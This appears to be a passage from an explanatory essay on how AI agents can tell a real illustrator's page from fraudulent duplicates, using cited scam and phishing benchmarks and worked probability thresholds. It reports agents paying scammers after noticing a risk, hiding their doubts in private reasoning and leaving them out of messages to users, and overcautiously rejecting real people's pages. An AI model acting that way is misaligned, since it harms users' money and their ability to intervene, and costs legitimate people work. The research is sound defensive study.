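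Agents were worse at noticing that a description fitted several things than at noticing a false statement in the question. A false statement conflicts with what the agent finds, but when several candidates are plausible, each seems to fit. Ellison's duplicates are an extreme case because the fraudster has removed almost every conflict.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that fit both an obscure target and a better-known alternative. Agents could search and ask yes-or-no questions, but the best of 17 models answered only 13.73% correctly. When the models were given the missing details, the best score was 71.50%. Allowing more rounds of searching and asking raised accuracy from about 14% to 20%, while requiring the agent to ask questions before answering raised it to 40%. Newer models may ask more readily, but the experiment suggests that developers should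 require agents to ask when several candidates remain.

The question also has to fit the kind of confusion the agent faces. "Do you mean the illustrator or the muralist?" would distinguish Ellison from her namesake but not from her duplicates. Asking who published the book, or whether the book gives a web address, could lead the agent to an anchor.

### Search differently, then group the results

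One search may show the agent only a small part of what exists. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), a commercial research agent answered the same prompt ten times. For a typical pair of runs, only about 1% of all the pages cited appeared in both. The overlap was about 12% for the organisations and other entities mentioned, and the tenth run still included new ones. The experiment used one agent and wasn't about finding people, but it shows how much an agent's sources can depend on chance.

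Repeating the same query might only return the same duplicates. The agent could instead search for the book's title, the publisher's list of illustrators, and Ellison's name with her city. It should avoid terms it has seen only on candidate profiles, such as an invented studio name.

Agents might not check other websites unless their instructions require it. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported scam websites to see whether agents would complete tasks on them. In one test, two models had explicit permission to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 attempts.

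The agent should then group pages that probably have the same maker and count each group as one source. Removing repeated web addresses isn't enough. *mimeo* ranks an expert's ideas by how many records support them, but according to its paper, this count may include syndicated copies, mirror sites or two records of the same talk.

A shared contact address is probably the best sign that one person made several of Ellison's duplicates, because the fraudster needs to receive the replies. Identical image files, or sites that all appeared in the same week, are weaker signs. But the agent shouldn't reject a whole group, because Ellison's own site could easily end up in it.

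### Use the anchor to find the right page

Giving an agent something reliable to check against is more useful than telling it to be careful. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would submit passwords and other private information to fake versions of 15 fictional services. Most defences that reduced leaks also made agents fail more genuine tasks. But when the user asked the agent to log in, most models both leaked less and completed more genuine logins if they had a list of trusted domains and instructions to check it. In the search for Ellison, the publisher's link could serve the same purpose as a trusted domain.

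Agents also need to continue with the user's task after they reject a fake. Ahmed and colleagues tested agents on phishing messages about genuine tasks, such as paying a real bill, where the correct address was in the agent's records or an earlier email. Agents reached the genuine site without leaking anything in only 0% to 27.7% of cases. An agent that recognises a duplicate of Ellison's site should therefore go back to the publisher's page and follow its link, so that the user can still reach the illustrator.

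The effect of that link can be calculated by continuing the invented example. After a page matched the publisher's information on city, profession and employer, the odds that it was Ellison's were 0.062. The chance that the publisher links to a page is 0.6 if it is hers and 0.005 if it is a copy. The new odds are

0.684/11 × 0.6/0.005 ≈ 7.5

which is a probability of 88%. (The 92% in the earlier calculation left out the three matching facts, which slightly favour the copies.)

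Suppose a festival where Ellison spoke also links to the page. If her real page has a 0.5 chance of getting such a link and a copy has a 0.02 chance, the link multiplies the odds by 25, to about 187:1, or a probability of 99.5%. This holds only if the festival got the address independently, perhaps from Ellison herself. If its staff copied the link from the publisher's page, the festival's link adds almost no evidence.

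These calculations assume that one of the twelve pages is Ellison's. But she might not have a website, or the agent's searches might have missed it. If there is a 30% chance that her page isn't among the twelve, each page starts with a 5.8% chance of being hers (0.7/12) instead of 8.3%.

| Evidence for a page | Her page is among the twelve | 30% chance that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Three matching facts | 6% | 4% |
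| Facts and the publisher's link | 88% | 84% |
| Facts and two independent links | 99.5% | 99.2% |

The agent should therefore include "none of these" among the possible answers, which also makes it consider whether it has searched well enough.

Each figure in the table is based on one page alone. If the publisher links to only one of the twelve pages, the absence of links to the other eleven counts against them. The probability for the linked page then rises from 88% to about 96%, assuming one of the twelve is Ellison's.

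The results depend heavily on estimates that an agent can't make precisely. If fraudsters obtained a publisher's link for 5% of copies instead of 0.5%, the 88% would fall to 43%. An agent should therefore focus more on how somebody could have faked a link than on the exact percentage.

### How sure does the agent need to be?

The required probability depends on what the agent is about to do. Let p be the probability that the page is Ellison's, B the benefit to the user of acting on the right page, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. If abstaining has a value of zero, the expected value of acting is

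pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when

p > L/(L + B)

Suppose the user wants to ask whether Ellison is free in the spring. A message to the wrong person wastes some time and reveals little, so L might equal B, which would make the threshold 50%. The publisher's link alone is enough, whether the probability is 88% or 84%.

If the user wants to pay a deposit, L might be 50 times B. The threshold is then 50/51, or 98%, and the agent needs the second link before it pays. It could send the question first and look for more evidence while it waits. A friendly reply wouldn't count as evidence, because the fraudster would send one too.

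The same reasoning shows when a further check is worthwhile. Suppose a phone call to the publisher would settle whether the page is Ellison's. Without the call, and with p at 88%, the agent would send the question at an expected loss of 0.12B, so the call is worth making only if it costs less than that. For the deposit, the agent would abstain without the call and lose an expected benefit of 0.88B, so a much more expensive check is justified.

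The value of p shouldn't simply be a model's stated confidence. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor results in *InteractComp* to systematic overconfidence. A better estimate would come from testing how often the agent is right when it has the same kind of evidence, such as one publisher's link and no second anchor.

### Suspicion has to stop the action

A threshold protects the user only if the agent obeys it. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* with the Scammer4U benchmark. They gave four models a fictional user's private details and sent the models to 91 fake websites. The strongest defence was an instruction to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe. Even with this instruction, agents submitted critical information, such as a social security number, card number or password, in 35.9% of the sessions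 where they had flagged the site as suspicious.

In one session, Llama 4 Scout reported that it "strongly" suspected a scam after it had submitted a social security number and card details. Without privacy guidance, agents leaked critical information in 72.7% of sessions. The strongest defence reduced this to 49.4%, but the researchers had decided in advance that a drop of at least 30 percentage points would count as enough.

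Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models. In their main experiment, they tested six models on 363 rebuilt scam websites, and the models completed the harmful action in 11–35% of cases. When asked directly whether a website was a scam, the same models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had previously deceived them. The direct question may have made them look more carefully, so this doesn't prove that they had recognised the danger during the original task.

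In 220 of the 492 cases where an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before acting. One agent questioned why a $150 rental deposit was going to a private individual, then paid it even though the website stated that the deposit wouldn't count towards the rent. Agents usually justified such decisions by pointing to the user's request, and sometimes treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

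This is a particular danger in hiring. Agents completed 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent might refuse to give someone impersonating Ellison the user's password but still pay them a deposit. The user's instruction to hire Ellison shouldn't count as permission to pay an account that nobody has connected to her.

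Wu and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. The warning reduced deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested, while completion of tasks on legitimate websites fell by 3 points. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

Because warnings don't stop every mistake, Roy and colleagues recommend a check that the agent's own reasoning can't override. For Ellison, separate software could block a payment unless the account details came from a page that an anchor had led to. The software wouldn't need to judge whether the agent sounded suspicious.

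### Giving the decision back to the user

An agent that can't reach the threshold could ask the user to choose among the candidates, but people are easily fooled by good copies. In *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026), participants checked social media accounts linked to a messaging contact to decide whether the contact was genuine. They accepted look-alike fake accounts in 93.33% of attack sessions, and nobody reported suspicion during those sessions. The attack's success rate was also high among participants who opened the linked accounts every time.

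Showing the user twelve similar portfolios would therefore move the mistake from the agent to the user. Explaining what separates them would be more useful. With one anchor, the agent could report that the publisher links to one site, that eleven others give a different email address, and that it has found no second source to confirm where a deposit should go. The user could then ask the publisher to forward a message.

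The explanation should include the agent's doubts. In 164 of the 220 cases where a deceived agent had noticed a specific risk, the agent mentioned the risk in its private reasoning but not in any of its messages. A user who read only the messages would have had no reason to intervene.

An agent that declines to choose should also tell the user what information it needs to decide, as *mimeo* does when it stops at an ambiguous name. An agent looking for Ellison could ask for the address printed in the book instead of replying only that it couldn't find her.

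### What happens to people who are hard to find?

Strict rules protect users, but they can also make real people lose work. An illustrator who publishes her own books may have no publisher's page, festival listing or other anchor. A rule that treats unconfirmed profiles as fake would exclude her even if nobody had ever copied her work.

People can mistake real profiles for fake ones. Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, showed 695 participants LinkedIn profiles and asked how far they agreed that each one was artificial. Participants agreed at least slightly for 40.8% of the profiles, all of which belonged to real people. The researchers had first explained how deepfakes can create false profiles and encouraged participants to expect some, so the 40.8% isn't an estimate of how often people make this mistake in ordinary life.

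The differences between groups are more informative. When participants saw only a name and photograph, they judged 43.6% of white men's profiles and 28.4% of Black women's profiles to be artificial. With the full profile, the figures were 45.8% and 36.3%, and with only the text, they were almost equal. Many participants used racial or gender stereotypes to explain their decisions. Participants also disagreed about whether typos and poor pictures were signs of a real profile or an artificial one.

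People make the opposite mistake too. To the 417 participants in *Does It Matter Who Said It?*, by Ruffin, Seo and colleagues, fake journalists with AI-generated photographs seemed more real than fake organisations or crude bot accounts. Neither experiment tested agents, but together they are a good reason not to tell an agent to reject profiles that "look artificial".

A missing link should also count differently for different people. If 60% of publishers link to their illustrators' sites, the absence of a link is some evidence against a page that claims to belong to a published illustrator, but no evidence against the page of someone who has no publisher. An agent that used the same figures for everyone would penalise people without publishers for lacking a link they could not have.

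The threshold has another weakness, which is that L and B measure only the user's losses and benefits. They leave out what Ellison loses if the agent wrongly passes her over. If H stands for that loss, then abstaining has an expected cost of pH, and the threshold becomes

L/(L + B + H)

Suppose H is ten times B. The threshold for asking about Ellison's availability falls from 50% to about 8%, which would justify contacting a little-known illustrator on weak evidence. The threshold for the deposit falls from 98% to 82%, so the agent would pay after finding only the publisher's link. But the user would be risking their own money partly for Ellison's benefit, and many users would reasonably refuse.

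The objection is therefore strongest against rules that reject a person outright. It is weaker against a rule that allows an enquiry but delays payment, although people without anchors would still wait longer for paid work and sometimes lose it.

Reducing L can help them more than demanding further proof. If a payment service held the deposit until the user had approved the first sketches, L might fall from 50B to 5B. The threshold would then be 83%, and the publisher's link would be enough to meet it. Some risk would remain, since a fraudster might deliver machine-made sketches in Ellison's style. A self-published illustrator could also print her web address in her books, which would give her readers an anchor even if no institution had mentioned her.

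### Existing tests measure something else

Two published benchmarks might seem to test whether an agent can find a person's real page among duplicates, but they have other purposes.

*PeopleSearchBench* contains 119 requests for people who meet certain criteria, such as senior machine-learning engineers who work at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area. An automated checker searches the web to see whether each person a service returns meets the criteria. The service also gets credit for finding up to ten qualified people and for providing enough information to contact them.

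Ellison's duplicates could do very well on this test because they describe a real illustrator with the right experience and supply a contact address. If the scoring didn't detect that they were copies, it might even count them as several qualified people. The benchmark's developers also acknowledge that it may undervalue people with little online presence, because its checks depend on public information. Their own product, Lessie, came first with 65.2 points out of 100, ahead of Exa with 55.0.

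*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) examines whether an AI system playing a character keeps to that character's life history. Two characters might have the same age, job and home town, but only one has lived in Japan. A system given only these shared details can't determine which past to describe.

He and Yu prove a limit on how well such a system can do. Suppose m characters share a profile, and a question has a different correct answer for each. The system receives the same information in every case, so it can't tailor its answer to the character. Each answer can be right for only one of them, so the system's average accuracy can't exceed 1/m. For similar reasons, an agent that chooses between twelve equally likely pages using only the biography they share can't expect to be right more than one time in twelve.

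In a small pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, systems given only the profile scored 0% at telling life histories apart, while those with access to records of the histories scored 87.5–100%. However, the test doesn't involve finding anyone online.

### How to test an agent on duplicates

A suitable test could use fictional people whose pages exist only in a closed copy of the web. The models couldn't then rely on what they had learned in training, and the duplicates couldn't harm anyone. Researchers could vary these features:

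| Feature | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Number of duplicates | 0, 1, 3 or 11 |
| Quality of the copying | Word for word, reworded, or reworded with one wrong detail |
| Rank of the real page | First, fifth or outside the first ten results |
| Authority signals | None, on the real page or on the duplicates |
| Anchor | Links to the real page, names the person without a link, or doesn't exist |
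| Real page | Present or absent |

Comparisons should use cases that differ in only one feature. Roy and colleagues first found that subtle scams seemed more dangerous than blatant ones. When they compared matched pairs of websites, agents leaked slightly less on the subtle versions, though the difference could have been due to chance. The subtle scams had seemed worse because they happened to be on types of site where agents leaked more anyway.

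The duplicates also need to be convincing. Roy and colleagues checked their own fake websites by asking 16 reviewers to distinguish them from captured phishing sites, and the reviewers were right only 47.5% of the time. A similar check could ask people to pick out the real portfolio from the duplicates without using any links. If they could do so easily, an agent might pass by noticing that the duplicates were poorly made.

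Some cases should contain several honest, independent pages that agree, because otherwise an agent trained to resist repetition could do well by ignoring all agreement. A simulated user should answer the agent's questions but know only what a real user might know. Deng and colleagues limited theirs to "yes", "no" and "I don't know" so that agents couldn't ask for the answer. Each case should run several times, because the same agent may find different pages on each attempt.

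The scoring should keep different mistakes apart:

| What the agent does | Real page present | Real page absent |
|---|---|---|
| Names the real page | Correct | Not possible |
| Names a duplicate or namesake | Wrong choice | Wrong choice |
| Reports that no candidate is right | Rejected real page | Correct |
| Reports that it can't tell | Abstention | Abstention |

A single accuracy score would hide differences that matter to the user. Suppose two agents each face 100 cases in which the real page is present. The first names the real page 80 times and a duplicate 20 times. The second names the real page 50 times, names a duplicate twice, and abstains 48 times.

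For enquiries, where L equals B, the first agent is more useful, with a total value of 60B compared with 48B for the second. For deposits, where L is 50B, the first agent's total is −920B and the second's is −50B. The second agent is right 96% of the time when it chooses, but this is below the 98% threshold, so the user would be better off if the agent never paid a deposit.

The test should score what the agent does as well as what it reports. An agent that warns that a profile may be fake and then sends the deposit there has made the wrong choice. Researchers should also record which pages the agent opened. In *ScamWorld*, agents correctly stopped and warned the user in 1,700 cases, but in 817 of those they stopped before the decisive evidence appeared on the screen. Some of these agents may have had other good reasons to stop. But an agent that distrusts every unfamiliar website would also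 get credit for avoiding Ellison's duplicates, even though it would reject her real site too.
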